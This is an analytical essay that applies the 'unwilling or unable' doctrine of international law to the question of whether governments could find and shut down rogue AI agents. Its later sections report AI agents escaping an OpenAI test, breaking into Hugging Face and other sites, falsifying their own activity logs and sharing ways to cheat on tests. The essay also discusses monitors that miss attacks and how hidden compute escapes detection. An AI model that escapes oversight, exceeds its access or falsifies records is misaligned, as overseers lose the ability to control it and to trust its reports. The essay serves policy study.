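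*The Unable or Unwilling Doctrine* (Blum and Goldberg, 2022) draws three conditions from the Court's cases. A host breaks its duty to protect other states from harm only if it had notice of the threat, had the capacity to deal with it and did not act diligently.

A host can have notice even if it denies any knowledge. In 1946 British warships struck mines in Albanian waters, and Albania denied knowing about them. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, the ICJ concluded that nobody could have laid the mines without Albania's knowledge, because Albania watched the strait so closely. The Court never established who laid them, but it held Albania responsible for failing to warn the ships, which it could have done without removing the mines. Lawyers have since read the case as requiring states to take reasonable care to discover such dangers. On that reading, a state whose agency stops searching,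 as Pakistan's ISI did with bin Laden, cannot easily plead ignorance.

In Congo v. Uganda (2005), Uganda complained that Congo, called Zaire until 1997, had tolerated rebels who attacked Uganda from a remote and mountainous border region. The Court refused to treat Zaire's inaction as toleration because neither government was in a position to stop the rebels. *The 'Unwilling or Unable' Test* (Corten, 2016) quotes this finding. For a later period, the Court found that Congo was acting against the rebels, and that both governments' efforts had failed because of the terrain.

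Corten explains the result by distinguishing a duty of effort, which the ICJ applied, from a duty of result. A host with a duty of effort is responsible only if it did not do what it reasonably could with the means it had. A duty of result would make it responsible whenever rebels attacked from its soil, however hard it had tried to stop them.

The judges also compared Zaire with its accuser. If Uganda, whose own people were under attack, could not stop the rebels, Zaire's failure to stop them was weak evidence of bad faith. A coercer can likewise check whether its own forces have ever done what it is demanding. *Twelve Key Questions on Self-Defense against Non-State Actors* (Gill and Tibori-Szabó, 2019) makes a similar point about 2006, when Lebanon could not disarm Hezbollah and even Israel's army struggled against it.

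Judge Peter Tomka objected that neither difficult terrain nor the absence of government in a region relaxes a state's duty of vigilance. His worry was reasonable, because a government could otherwise escape its duty by staying away from the places where rebels gather. The duty of effort partly answers his objection, since a host must still use whatever means it has. Blum and Goldberg add that capacity here means practical capacity, so a host cannot use its own laws as an excuse. Yemen's ban on extraditing citizens, for example, would not have excused leaving Anwar al-Awlaki free.

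How much effort is enough remains disputed. Some scholars would demand more of states with greater knowledge and capacity. Blum and Goldberg think the best guidance may come from a nineteenth-century arbitration over Confederate warships built in British shipyards, in which the arbitrators required care in proportion to the risk. On that approach, a host whose inaction could lead to thousands of deaths must do more than one whose inaction might lead to the loss of a few cattle.

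### Saif al-Islam Gaddafi and the militia in Zintan

Under Article 17 of the Rome Statute, its founding treaty, the ICC must leave a case to a state that is investigating or prosecuting it, unless that state is unwilling or unable to do so genuinely. To assess unwillingness, the judges look for proceedings meant to shield the suspect, unjustified delay, or a lack of independence. To assess inability, they ask whether the national justice system has collapsed or become unavailable, so that the state cannot obtain the accused or the evidence, or cannot otherwise carry out the proceedings.

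In November 2011 a militia from the town of Zintan captured Saif al-Islam Gaddafi, a son of Libya's fallen ruler. The ICC had issued a warrant for him that June. Libya wanted to try him itself, and in May 2012 it asked the ICC to give up the case. The host state insisted that it was able to act, which Gaddafi's lawyers disputed.

On 31 May 2013 the judges found Libya unable. Libya had failed at the last step of compliance. The government knew where Gaddafi was, and Libyans had already seized him, but in eighteen months it had not managed to move him from the militia's custody to Tripoli. The judges also found that the government did not fully control the prisons that held some of the witnesses, and had not been able to get Gaddafi a defence lawyer. They also kept the case because Libya had not shown it was investigating the same conduct as the ICC, and the appeal judges upheld the decision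 on that ground in 2014.

The evidence of inability was strong because Libya had to concede, against its own interest in holding the trial, that it did not have the defendant.

In October 2013 the judges left the case of Abdullah al-Senussi, the former intelligence chief, to the Libyan courts, so they did not find Libya incapable in general. Al-Senussi was in a government prison in Tripoli. The two cases concerned the same country in the same year, so an outsider learns more from who holds a particular prisoner than from how weak the state looks overall.

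Later events support the finding about Gaddafi. The militia let him appear by video link at his trial in Tripoli, where a court sentenced him to death in 2015, but it never handed him over, and it freed him in 2017. Libya did not surrender him to the ICC either, and the judges reported this to the Security Council in December 2014. The government might still have bargained harder. It evidently had a channel to the captors, because Osama al-Juwaili, who led Zintan's military council at the time of the capture, then served as Libya's defence minister for a year. But under Article 17, the judges had to decide whether Libya could obtain the accused, not whether it had done its best, as they would have under a duty of effort.

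### Deeks's six factors

The UN Charter forbids states to use force against one another, but Article 51 preserves their right of self-defence if an armed attack occurs. Supporters of the "unwilling or unable" doctrine argue that a state attacked by an armed group in another country may strike the group there without the host's consent if the host is unwilling or unable to stop it. Either condition is enough, so a government relying on the doctrine need not decide which applies.

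Ashley Deeks, a former State Department lawyer, thought the phrase "unwilling or unable" was too vague to restrain anyone. In *Unwilling or Unable* (Deeks, 2012), she reviewed two centuries of cross-border force and proposed six factors for the victim state to consider.

The victim state should first seek the host's *consent or cooperation*. In 1877 the American secretary of war told General William Sherman to invite Mexican officials to help suppress raids into Texas. The victim does not need the unwilling or unable doctrine if the host consents. Deeks thinks a refusal may count against the host, but it can be weak evidence of bad faith, as when President Saleh refused American advisers in Yemen.

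The *nature of the threat* covers the group's size, the seniority of its members, the sophistication of its attacks and how soon it may attack again. A victim expecting several attacks within a week will understandably demand more of the host. But Deeks notes that a large, well-organised group is harder for any state to suppress. A host facing such a group is therefore more likely to fail despite an honest effort.

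The victim should also make a *request* and allow time for a response. Almost every state that has publicly defended such a strike has said that it first asked the host to act. In the Second World War, Britain asked Norway to investigate whether a German ship in Norwegian waters was carrying British prisoners, and raided the ship only afterwards. Deeks allows an exception if asking would be futile or if the host might warn the target, and she uses it to explain why the United States made no request to Pakistan before the Abbottabad raid.

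Assessing the host's *control and capacity* is easiest when the host admits its weakness. By the time American troops attacked North Vietnamese bases in Cambodia in 1970, Prince Sihanouk, who had recently lost power there, had conceded that he could not remove the North Vietnamese from several provinces. Georgia made no such admission in 2002, when Russia attacked Chechen rebels in the Pankisi Gorge. It said it was restoring order itself, and the United States had begun training Georgian troops for that purpose. Deeks suggests that other states may have condemned Russia partly for ignoring these efforts.

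The victim must then judge the host's *proposed means*. Deeks imagines that a thousand rebels with military weapons have been attacking Macedonia. Bulgaria, the host, offers to send police against them, but Macedonia thinks only the army could stop them. In cases of doubt, Deeks would have Macedonia accept the plan and reconsider if it fails. This is sound advice for anyone testing a claim of inability, because a host that chose its own plan cannot easily blame the coercer if the plan fails.

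The last factor is *prior interactions*. In 1842 Britain complained that, during a Canadian rebellion a few years earlier, an American militia regiment had stood and watched while shots were fired from American soil. Such inaction is hard to attribute to weakness. But Deeks warns against relying on old failures if the host has since changed its government or strengthened its army, and she thinks the victim state should ask again even after earlier refusals.

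Deeks leaves the victim to decide how much weight to give each factor. Two governments could therefore apply the same list in good faith and reach opposite conclusions.

### Whether the doctrine is law

Chachko and Deeks (2016), in *Which States Support the 'Unwilling and Unable' Test?*, listed ten states that had explicitly endorsed the doctrine: the United States, Britain, Germany, the Netherlands, the Czech Republic, Canada, Australia, Russia, Turkey and Israel. They counted Belgium, Iran and South Africa as implicit supporters, and classed France, India and several others as ambiguous. The objectors were Syria, Venezuela, Ecuador, Cuba, Brazil and Mexico. The list somewhat overstates support, because it classifies each state by the closest it ever came to supporting the doctrine. Russia is listed as a supporter because of its position on Georgia, although in 2014 it warned that American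 strikes in Syria without the government's consent would be aggression.

Corten counted more strictly. He found that only four of the 15 states that had joined the American-led bombing in Syria had explicitly invoked the doctrine at the UN. Canada was one of them, yet its foreign minister had told parliament in October 2014 that there was no legal basis for intervening in Syria. Corten suspects Canada changed its position for political reasons, since the law had not changed.

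The number of supporters matters because a practice becomes customary law only when states generally follow it in the belief that the law requires them to. In *Ashley Deeks’ Problematic Defense of the “Unwilling or Unable” Test*, published in Opinio Juris, Kevin Jon Heller quoted a footnote in Deeks's draft in which she conceded that she had found no case of states clearly saying that they followed the test out of legal obligation. He also pointed out that the law of neutrality, to which she had traced the test, applies to wars between states. He thought she had ignored contrary cases too, such as the condemnation of Israel's 1985 raid on the Palestine Liberation Organization's headquarters in Tunisia.

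Corten's deeper objection is that the doctrine lets other states punish a host for failing to do something it has no duty to do. Syria was fighting the Islamic State and asking other governments for help. The United States told the Security Council that Syria "cannot and will not confront these safe havens effectively itself", but never asked for Syria's consent. Brian Egan, the State Department's legal adviser, later said that inability is clearest when a host has lost control of the territory. Zaire's lack of control over its border had helped to clear it at the ICJ, but a similar weakness in Syria became a justification for foreign air strikes.

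Gill and Tibori-Szabó accept that a host state's inability is not a breach of duty, but think force may still be lawful. They say the right of self-defence comes from the group's attack, not from the host's failure, and the victim may act only if no other feasible means would stop the group. They think fighting the Islamic State only in Iraq would have been futile because its base and oil were in Syria. Corten argues that Article 51 allows a state to strike back only at whoever attacked it, and that bombing Syrian territory is force against Syria. The three disagree over whether a state's territory can become a lawful target when the state has done nothing wrong, and the ICJ has not accepted that it can.

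Critics also say that the doctrine serves powerful states. Deeks concedes that her factors favor states strong enough to use force abroad, because she took them mainly from those states' explanations. She answers that a detailed test would restrain the governments that helped to shape it. Her answer would be more persuasive if the United States had not skipped her first factor in Syria.

Blum and Goldberg would make the distinction between "unwilling" and "unable" matter again. They argue that a victim state may sometimes enter another state's territory out of necessity, as someone may break into a cabin in a storm, but must then pay for the damage. An unable host would receive compensation, and an unwilling one would receive less or nothing. The principle is fair, but it would give a host that had been sheltering the group a new reason to claim inability, and the attacker a new reason to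 call a weak host unwilling.

### Servers in another country

*The Geography of Cyber Conflict* (Deeks, 2013) applies the "unwilling or unable" test to an imagined attack in which Hezbollah uses servers in Turkey to feed false coordinates to Israeli military aircraft, causing two to crash. Deeks argues that before disabling the servers, Israel should ask whether Turkey is willing and able to stop the attack. She considers only cyber attacks with effects like those of a military strike. She also assumes that a country that is neutral in a war need not block attacks that merely cross its public networks, but must not let a combatant launch attacks from its servers.

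Her factors are harder to apply to computers. If Turkey asks how Israel knows the servers are in Turkey, the answer may reveal Israel's methods. Israel may know little about Turkey's technical skill, because governments hide their cyber capabilities far more carefully than their tanks. A warning is also more damaging, since an attacker can switch to another country's servers much more easily than a militia can move its camps.

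The judgment becomes easier in one respect, because if the host says it will shut down a server, the victim can see almost at once whether the attack stops. That makes it more reasonable to let the host try first, unless the damage is too great to risk a failed attempt. But Deeks adds that a host might count as unable if its plan would harm bystanders and the victim's would not. The victim could misjudge the harm its own plan would do. When the American military took down a Saudi website in 2008, it accidentally disrupted more than 300 servers in several countries.

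Governments still disagree about whether they have a legal duty to stop harmful cyber operations from their territory. In 2015 a UN group of government experts agreed, as a voluntary norm, that states should not knowingly let others use their territory for internationally wrongful acts by computer. Its successor said in 2021 that a state that learns of such an act should take reasonable and feasible steps to address it and may ask for help if it lacks the capacity, but is not expected to monitor everything on its networks. France, Germany and the Netherlands have treated the duty as binding, as did the African Union in 2024. Britain, the United States and Israel have said they do not see enough state practice to establish a binding rule.

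The norm is also hard to apply to rogue AI agents, because only states and similar bodies can commit internationally wrongful acts, and there may be no state behind the agents. The Corfu Channel judgment may be a better precedent. It held Albania responsible for failing to warn ships about mines it must have known were in its waters, although nobody had proved who laid them. Similarly, a government that knew of dangerous software on its territory might have to warn other countries even if it could not trace or stop the software.

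### Who decides, on what evidence, and how soon

Few claims of inability reach a judge. The ICJ can hear a case only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction, and Iran did not appear in the 1980 hostages case. The ICC deals only with a short list of grave crimes. A state acting in self-defence decides for itself whether the host is unable to act, and the Security Council can only review that decision afterwards. The United States, Britain and Russia have all invoked the "unwilling or unable" doctrine, and each can veto a resolution against itself. Corten fears a return to the nineteenth century, when states judged for themselves whether force was necessary.

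The rules of evidence are not settled either. In Congo v. Uganda, the accusing state had to prove toleration and could not. Gill and Tibori-Szabó say that a state claiming self-defence must produce convincing evidence of the attack and its author, but admit the standard of proof is ambiguous. States have also not agreed on how much proof of the host's inability is enough. The best evidence may be secret, and Deeks expects a state that withholds its intelligence to face strong challenges unless it can later show, from less sensitive sources, that the group was there.

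No rule fixes how long a host state has to act. Deeks would allow a reasonable time, depending on how soon the next attack may come, and none if the host flatly refuses. The Taliban had 17 days between President Bush's demand and the first American strikes in October 2001, while Libya had a year and a half to get Gaddafi out of Zintan before the ICC ruled. During a cyber attack, a host may have only minutes. Deeks suggests that governments agree in advance on when one may act inside another's networks, as the United States and several other countries have agreed on boarding ships suspected of carrying weapons of mass destruction.

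## Could a government find rogue AI agents on its territory?

Before a government can comply with a demand over rogue AI agents, it has to learn that they exist and then locate the computers they are using. In July 2026, AI agents broke into a company that could not tell whose they were, and their developer took more than a week to realise they were its own.

### What outsiders could have known in July 2026

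The company was Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. The agents ran on models that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was testing. They acted without permission but apparently still depended on OpenAI's computers, so they were only partly rogue. The dates below come from Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, and from *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*.

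| Date | What happened | What someone outside both companies could know |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July | The agents took their first recorded action, on a computer outside Hugging Face | Nothing |
| 11 July | They entered Hugging Face's main systems | Nothing |
| 13 July | Hugging Face shut them out | Nothing |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced the break-in | AI agents did it, and nobody knew which model they used |
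| 18–19 July | OpenAI staff began to see signs that their models had escaped a test | The same |
| 21 July | OpenAI said that its models were responsible | Who had built them |
| 28 July | OpenAI said that they had also broken into accounts on four public services | That Hugging Face was not the only target |

The campaign lasted about four and a half days, and the agents spent just over two of those days inside Hugging Face's systems. They took about 17,600 actions, most of which failed. OpenAI's confirmation came ten days after the break-in, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*.

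Hugging Face found the intruders itself, because it was already using AI to sort its security alerts. It then had AI models read the log of the intruders' actions, which took hours instead of the usual days, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The commercial models it tried first refused the task, because their safeguards could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone planning one. A government's investigators could meet the same refusals, and few victims of such an attack would be as well equipped as Hugging Face.

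A government with no access to either company would have known nothing about the attack before 16 July, unless Hugging Face's report to the police had reached it. Hugging Face has not said when it made that report, and the FBI declined to comment to Forlini. On 16 July a government would have learned of the attack but would probably have looked for the wrong culprit, because Hugging Face suggested that the agents might be using a commercial model whose safeguards someone had bypassed, or an open-weight model without any. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* explains that the models in fact belonged to OpenAI, which had deliberately reduced their safeguards for a test. Until OpenAI's staff saw the signs, an American official could have honestly but wrongly told a foreign government that no American company had lost control of its agents.

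American law did not clearly require OpenAI to report the break-in to anyone. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) concludes that the reporting laws of California, New York and Illinois arguably did not cover it. Most of the categories in those laws require death, injury or enormous damage. A California emergency-services official later told legislators that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local.

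Inspectors inside OpenAI might have learned of the problem sooner, but access alone would not have been enough. Sabin (2026) reports in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that a monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, and that the staff on call decided the test could continue. About a month before that, another team had seen agents using the internet without permission. OpenAI had the information but did not grasp what it meant. Mission Local, citing the evaluation group METR, reports that the agents also falsified parts of their own activity logs, which could have misled an inspector who relied on them.

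### A wiki in the wrong country

A different group of OpenAI's agents had been active on the open internet since May. They used DseWiki, a nearly dormant German-language site for programmers, as a message board, and made more than 15,000 edits to share ways of cheating on their tests. Independent researchers discovered this in late August while searching the web for traces of AI agents. Seetharaman and Satter made it public on 4 September in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*.

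The researchers linked the agents to OpenAI without needing access to the company. About half of the accounts had names suggesting a link to it, such as "OpenAIResearcher". Public server logs showed that much of the activity came from Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, which OpenAI sometimes uses. The edits stopped abruptly after visits from addresses connected with OpenAI, according to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*. A government could have done the same, but the account names made it easy. Without them, the logs would have pointed only to Azure, which has a great many customers.

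Press reports called the site German, but Cornelißen (2026), in *Wie OpenAIs Agenten ein Grazer Wiki übernahmen*, explains that it is in Graz, Austria. A coercer that relied on the press would have sent its demand to Berlin, and Germany could truthfully have replied that it had no such server. Austria could have taken the site offline, but that would not have stopped the agents, which were only visiting it.

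Agents can be "on" a country's territory in several senses. The model runs on specialised chips, usually in a data centre. The agent's commands may run on an ordinary server elsewhere, and the website it misuses may be in a third country. In the Hugging Face case, the agents used an unsecured machine belonging to a customer of Modal Labs, a cloud company, as the base for their attack. Hugging Face could trace commands back to machines like that one, but not to the chips running the model. A demand that a host locate "the agents" should therefore specify which of these computers the host must find.

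By June the wiki's moderator had noticed something wrong and started deleting pages, and the agents then made backup copies. But a moderator deleting junk pages has no particular reason to call the government. Whether officials would have heard from OpenAI depends on the country. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents within 15 days, and the worst within two days. The European Commission confirmed that it had received a report on the wiki but would not say when. In Washington, two members of Congress had asked OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in whether it knew of similar cases, and one of them said the company had refused to answer.

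Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* that outside researchers soon traced agents to at least 12 more websites. One was a public crime-statistics site run by the FBI, which the agents queried with access keys that other people had left exposed online. Kenneth DeGraff, an independent researcher, found some of these queries in a log on Vanderbilt University's public web-statistics page, and he, rather than the FBI, publicly explained what they were.

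### Three places the agents could run

The difficulty of locating agents depends mostly on who controls the machines.

| Where the agents run | Who might notice them | What a government would need |
|---|---|---|
| A large cloud, such as Microsoft's or Amazon's | The provider, which knows which customer is using each machine | An internet address, a time and a legal order to the provider |
| Rented or hijacked servers | A small hosting firm, or an owner who has no idea | Quick answers from many firms, often in several countries |
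| Private machines running an open-weight model | The owner, who may be the person hiding them | Purchase records, informants or electricity data |

In a *large cloud*, discovering that rogue agents are present is harder than locating them. Businesses run huge numbers of legitimate AI agents, and a provider does not normally monitor what its customers' programs are doing. Until somebody complains, rogue agents collecting data look much like permitted ones. After a complaint, the provider can use the network address and the time of the activity to identify the account. But the account may belong to an AI developer running thousands of tests, in which case the government also needs the developer's records.

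*Rented or hijacked servers* give investigators less time. According to Hugging Face, its intruders worked from many temporary machines and moved the channel that controlled them from one public service to another. If the police take a week to get an answer from a hosting firm, the machine they asked about will probably no longer exist, and the firm may not have kept its logs. The owner of a hijacked server is a victim and has nothing to report until the bill looks unusual, which may not happen. In 2018 the security company RedLock found that intruders mining cryptocurrency on a Tesla cloud account had kept processor use low to avoid attention.

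*Private machines* leave a government with no provider to ask. Running a model this way is ordinary. When commercial models refused to help Hugging Face, it ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own machines, and noted as an advantage that none of the intruders' data left its systems. The same privacy would protect someone running rogue agents, because a government would not see the model's work passing through another company. It might still see the agents' traffic to the websites they used, and the machines would also need electricity.

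### What a power meter can show

Nvidia's DGX B300, a server with eight AI chips and enough memory to run a very large open-weight model, draws about 14 kilowatts at full load. An average American home uses about 10,500 kilowatt-hours a year, or a steady 1.2 kilowatts.

| Servers | Power at full load | Equivalent in average American homes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 kW | About 12 |
| 100 | 1.4 MW | About 1,200 |
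| 10,000 | 140 MW | About 117,000 |

Cooling might add a third to each figure. Even so, one server uses about as much power as two electric cars charging at home. A hundred servers would need a connection like a small factory's, so the local electricity company would know that the site used a lot of power, but not what for.

The operator of a national or regional grid sees much less. Demand on the main Texas grid reached a record of about 85,500 megawatts in August 2023. A 1% forecasting error that day would have been 855 megawatts, about six times the 140 megawatts that all 10,000 servers would draw. An operator would not find the servers by watching total demand. It would hear of them if they were all in one place, because nobody can connect 140 megawatts without asking. In Texas, a new customer that wants 75 megawatts or more has to go through a special review. If the servers were divided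 among three sites, each site would fall below that limit.

Rogue agents might need far fewer than 10,000 servers. About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, according to Mission Local. One server can handle many agents at once, because at any given moment most of them are waiting for a website or program to respond. If a server could handle 50, which is only a guess, 14 servers would be enough for 700 agents. They would draw about 200 kilowatts, roughly what a large supermarket uses. OpenAI's models may need more computing than an open-weight model, so the true figure could be several times higher without drawing a grid operator's attention.

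A reader commenting on Hugging Face's disclosure wrote that GLM-5.2 runs on an even smaller set-up, four of Nvidia's Spark desktop computers. Each has a 240-watt power supply, so all four would draw less power than a kettle. They would be slow, but a few agents that didn't need to work quickly could run on them indefinitely.

Electricity data can only reveal unexplained hardware, so it is also useless for finding agents in a cloud or on a hijacked server. The data centre was already drawing power for its customers, and it uses much the same amount whether or not the programs on its chips are permitted.

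### What hidden miners got away with

Governments have spent years looking for unexplained hardware that uses a lot of power, including the specialised computers that cryptocurrency miners run day and night to earn digital coins. Like AI servers, these machines need electricity, cooling and an internet connection.

China ordered its bitcoin miners to close in the spring and summer of 2021. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimated that China's share of world mining fell to zero in July and August, then returned to about 22% in September, second only to the United States. The centre concluded that miners were operating covertly, using off-grid power and small, scattered sites.

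The centre put Chinese mining that September at about 30 exahashes a second, or 30 billion billion calculations. Machines of the time used perhaps 50 to 70 joules for every trillion calculations, so the hidden miners were drawing between 1.5 and 2.1 gigawatts, enough to run more than 100,000 of the AI servers described above. The estimate relies on the internet addresses that miners appear to use, which they can disguise. The sudden fall to zero and equally sudden return suggest that many miners never stopped and hid for two months. But even if the true figure was half as large, one of the world's most capable states had left a very large amount of banned hardware running.

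Some of that may have been unwillingness. Local officials had profited from mining, and some helped to hide it. In 2023 a court sentenced Xiao Yi, a former Communist Party chief of Fuzhou, in Jiangxi province, to life in prison for bribery and abusing his power to support a mining company. State media reported that he had ordered officials to falsify electricity statistics to conceal the company's consumption. Most of this happened before the national ban, but it shows that a central government relying on electricity data depends on the honesty of the people who compile it.

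Kuwait did better with a smaller problem. In the spring of 2025, during a power shortage, the interior ministry raided houses where people were mining cryptocurrency. Officials said that miners were using about 100 homes in the southern district of Wafra, and that some of these consumed up to 20 times the normal amount of electricity. After the raids, the district's consumption fell by 55%. Electricity data can evidently expose hidden computers if they are close together and use much more power than nearby homes. But Kuwait had banned mining in 2023, so it took nearly two years to act, and it did so when miners were worsening its own power shortage. It might not have acted on a foreign government's complaint about AI agents.

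Cryptocurrency miners are probably easier to find than rogue agents would be. A miner earns in proportion to the power he uses, so he has a reason to keep expanding, which makes him easier to notice. Agents that needed only to keep running could stay on one server, whose power use would not stand out in a large air-conditioned house in a Kuwaiti summer. But hidden mining often harms only the electricity company, whereas the victims of agents that attack hospitals or banks will complain and can give investigators network addresses to start from. A government is therefore more likely to catch small groups of agents through what they do online than through the power they use.

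### Who owns the machines

Few countries have much AI hardware. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated in 2025 that the United States hosted about 75% of the computing power in the AI supercomputers it had catalogued, and China about 15%. Companies owned about 80% of the catalogued computing power. The catalogue covered only a fraction of the world's AI hardware, so these shares are rough. Researchers at the University of Oxford, whose figures The New York Times published in June 2025, found specialised AI data centres in only 32 countries. American and Chinese companies ran more than 90% of the data centres that other organisations could use.

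A coercer can use this geography to check a host's reply. If a country has no AI data centre, a large population of agents is unlikely to be running there, so the host's denial is easy to believe. The country could still have a few private machines running agents, or ordinary servers that relay commands from agents whose model runs elsewhere. The government might be unable to find either, but blocking one relay would bring little harm or benefit.

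Finding agents is harder for a host whose data centres belong to foreign firms. Its police can enter the building, but the machines inside look alike, and the records showing which customer uses each one may be in another country. The host has to ask the company, whose head office may be subject to a different government. If the company is American, a 2018 US law, the CLOUD Act, lets US authorities obtain data it controls, wherever the data is stored. The US government might then be able to locate agents in an Irish data centre, for example, before the Irish government could.

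Such a host can truthfully say that it cannot locate the agents, and an American coercer would have little reason to punish it, because the coercer could get the answer itself. The host can still be judged on whether and how soon it asked the company. It could also have required foreign cloud firms, as a condition of building there, to keep customer records within its reach and answer urgent requests within hours. A government that has had years to write such a rule but has not is less able than it could have been, though most governments have had no reason to consider one until now.

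If a Chinese firm runs the data centre and the United States makes the demand, neither the host nor the United States may be able to get the records. Beijing could get them but might prefer not to. The host could be honest and willing and still have nothing to report. The United States would then have to press Beijing, since threatening the host would not produce the records.

The United States and China would find it hardest to claim that they cannot locate agents in a large cloud, since their own companies hold most of the records. Even so, the claim would not be absurd. The American government had legal power over OpenAI throughout July 2026, but it had no reason to use it until someone told it there was something to look for.

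## Could a government shut down the agents it found?

Suppose investigators have traced an internet address to a cloud account running agents that are attacking hospitals abroad. To stop the agents, the government needs the legal power to order a shutdown, someone able to carry out the order, and good reason to think no copy is still running elsewhere.

When Pakistan handed over Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, he was no longer in Pakistan, but sending the coercer a disk containing the agents would not stop the copies already running. The coercer should therefore demand that every copy be shut down and not restarted.

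A handover could still provide some useful evidence. An agent consists of a model and some much smaller files that hold its instructions, notes and passwords. Anyone can download an open-weight model again, so deleting it from one machine achieves little. But the smaller files and the machine's logs may show where other copies are, and a host that wipes the machine too quickly destroys that evidence.

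### Who may order a stop

Congress has not yet passed a law on shutting down rogue AI systems. On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced a bill. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November, and Lieu wanted it passed before the current Congress ended.

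The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require large AI companies to keep the ability to stop their models running, cut off users and shut a system down. The homeland security secretary could order a company to take those steps after determining that a serious incident had occurred. The company would have to obey even while it appealed, and government inspectors would check that it had. Defying the order could cost $20 million a day, about 15 times the daily revenue of the smallest product the bill covers. The bill counts a system's pursuit of a goal that its developer or operator did not intend as an incident, so the secretary could act even if no one had died.

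The bill covers only systems whose development used more than $100 million of computing, and only companies that sell access to them and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. It also excludes incidents during structured testing. Broadband Breakfast notes that the Hugging Face break-in began in a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. A government lawyer could argue that the test ended when the agents entered another company's computers, but would still have to explain how the bill covered an unreleased model.

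Open-weight models are a larger gap. The bill exempts personal, academic and non-commercial use, so someone running a downloaded model at home would not be covered. Some capable models might also cost too little to qualify. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, said the computing for the final training run of its V3 model cost less than $6 million. The secretary could widen the definitions by rule, but no rule would let a developer stop a copy on someone else's machine. The law would also depend on the cooperation of the companies it does cover, as DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) points out.

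The American government has already forced an American company, Anthropic, to switch off two models without such a law. On 12 June 2026 it issued an export-control directive barring foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the order covered foreigners inside the United States, including the company's own employees, and Anthropic had to disable both models for everyone to comply. Anthropic understood that the government was worried about a method of bypassing Fable's safeguards, but thought the order unjustified. The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*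 that Anthropic had restored global access to Fable 5.

This is good evidence that a government can quickly stop a service run by a company under its jurisdiction, even one with hundreds of millions of users. It is weak evidence that a government could shut down rogue agents, because Anthropic still controlled both models and neither was trying to keep running. The directive was aimed at foreigners but also cut off Americans.

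Other governments have partial powers. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to ask the developer of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it, and to fine one that does not comply. Chinese regulators can order a company to suspend an AI service. Most governments would have to use older powers, such as a warrant to seize a computer. These work when the machine is in the country and the police know its address, but they are little use against a company with no staff or property there.

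### Who could carry out the order

In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI stated that a central system could stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. A job is a block of work, such as a test, that runs on the company's machines. The most capable AI systems run across many computers, so OpenAI needs a system that can reach all of them.

Deciding to give the order may take much longer than carrying it out. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes OpenAI's procedure in September. An AI monitor alerted staff to dangerous behaviour, and they had to pause the activity unless they identified a false alarm within 30 minutes. OpenAI says this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before its agents broke into Hugging Face. But the company already knew the details of that attack when it made the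 estimate, and a monitor may miss an unfamiliar one. When Anthropic ran a monitor ten times on 40 simulated attacks, half of the attacks were never caught and only eight were caught every time.

The 35 seconds also apply only to a company stopping its own jobs. A host state that runs none of the machines has to identify the company, find someone there with authority to stop the agents, and persuade or compel that person to do so. The company may ask for a court order first. Once it agrees, it can stop the agents about as fast in a foreign data centre as in its own country, so nearly all the delay comes from these earlier steps.

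If the company refuses, the host could cut the power to the data centre. Officials would have to disconnect it from the grid, then enter the building and turn off its backup batteries and diesel generators. Cutting the power would also stop the work of every other customer there, perhaps including the host's own hospitals and banks. It might not stop the agents, since cloud software often restarts interrupted work on machines elsewhere.

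Governments without AI companies of their own therefore depend on foreign ones to act. Csernatoni and Pawlak (2026), in *When AI Agents Attack*, argue that the European Union should reduce its strategic dependence on the most advanced American models. European models would give European officials more companies they could give orders to, but would not help with agents running on American or downloaded models.

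A host could also try to block the credentials, such as passwords and access keys, that the agents need for their work. The software company Salesforce sells a product for this called Agent Kill Switch, and says the block holds even if an agent tries to evade it. But a business can block only the credentials it controls, and rogue agents may be using keys stolen from many organisations. A host could order firms on its territory to cancel the keys they recognised. This would hamper the agents, but the model would keep running.

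### What malware clean-ups achieved

Governments have not yet had to remove rogue agents from thousands of machines, but they have tried to remove malicious programs. The best-measured case is Conficker, a worm that began spreading through Windows computers in November 2008. Security companies took over the internet addresses that infected machines contacted for instructions. The worm's makers lost control of the machines, and researchers could count how many were still contacting those addresses.

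*Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (2015), by Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten of Delft University of Technology, used six years of these records to compare clean-up across countries. Nearly a million machines were still infected. Some countries, including Germany, had set up national centres to help people clean their computers, but the researchers found no visible effect. Differences between countries depended much more on factors such as how developed their networks were and how much unlicensed software people used. Clean-up seemed even slower than the replacement of old Windows XP computers, so probably nobody was looking after many of the infected machines.

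The Conficker figures may understate what governments can do in an emergency, because the worm's makers had abandoned it and some internet providers may have thought it too harmless to bother their customers about. Still, the cleanup was unfinished after six years, even though investigators knew the infected machines' network addresses and no opponent was trying to hide them.

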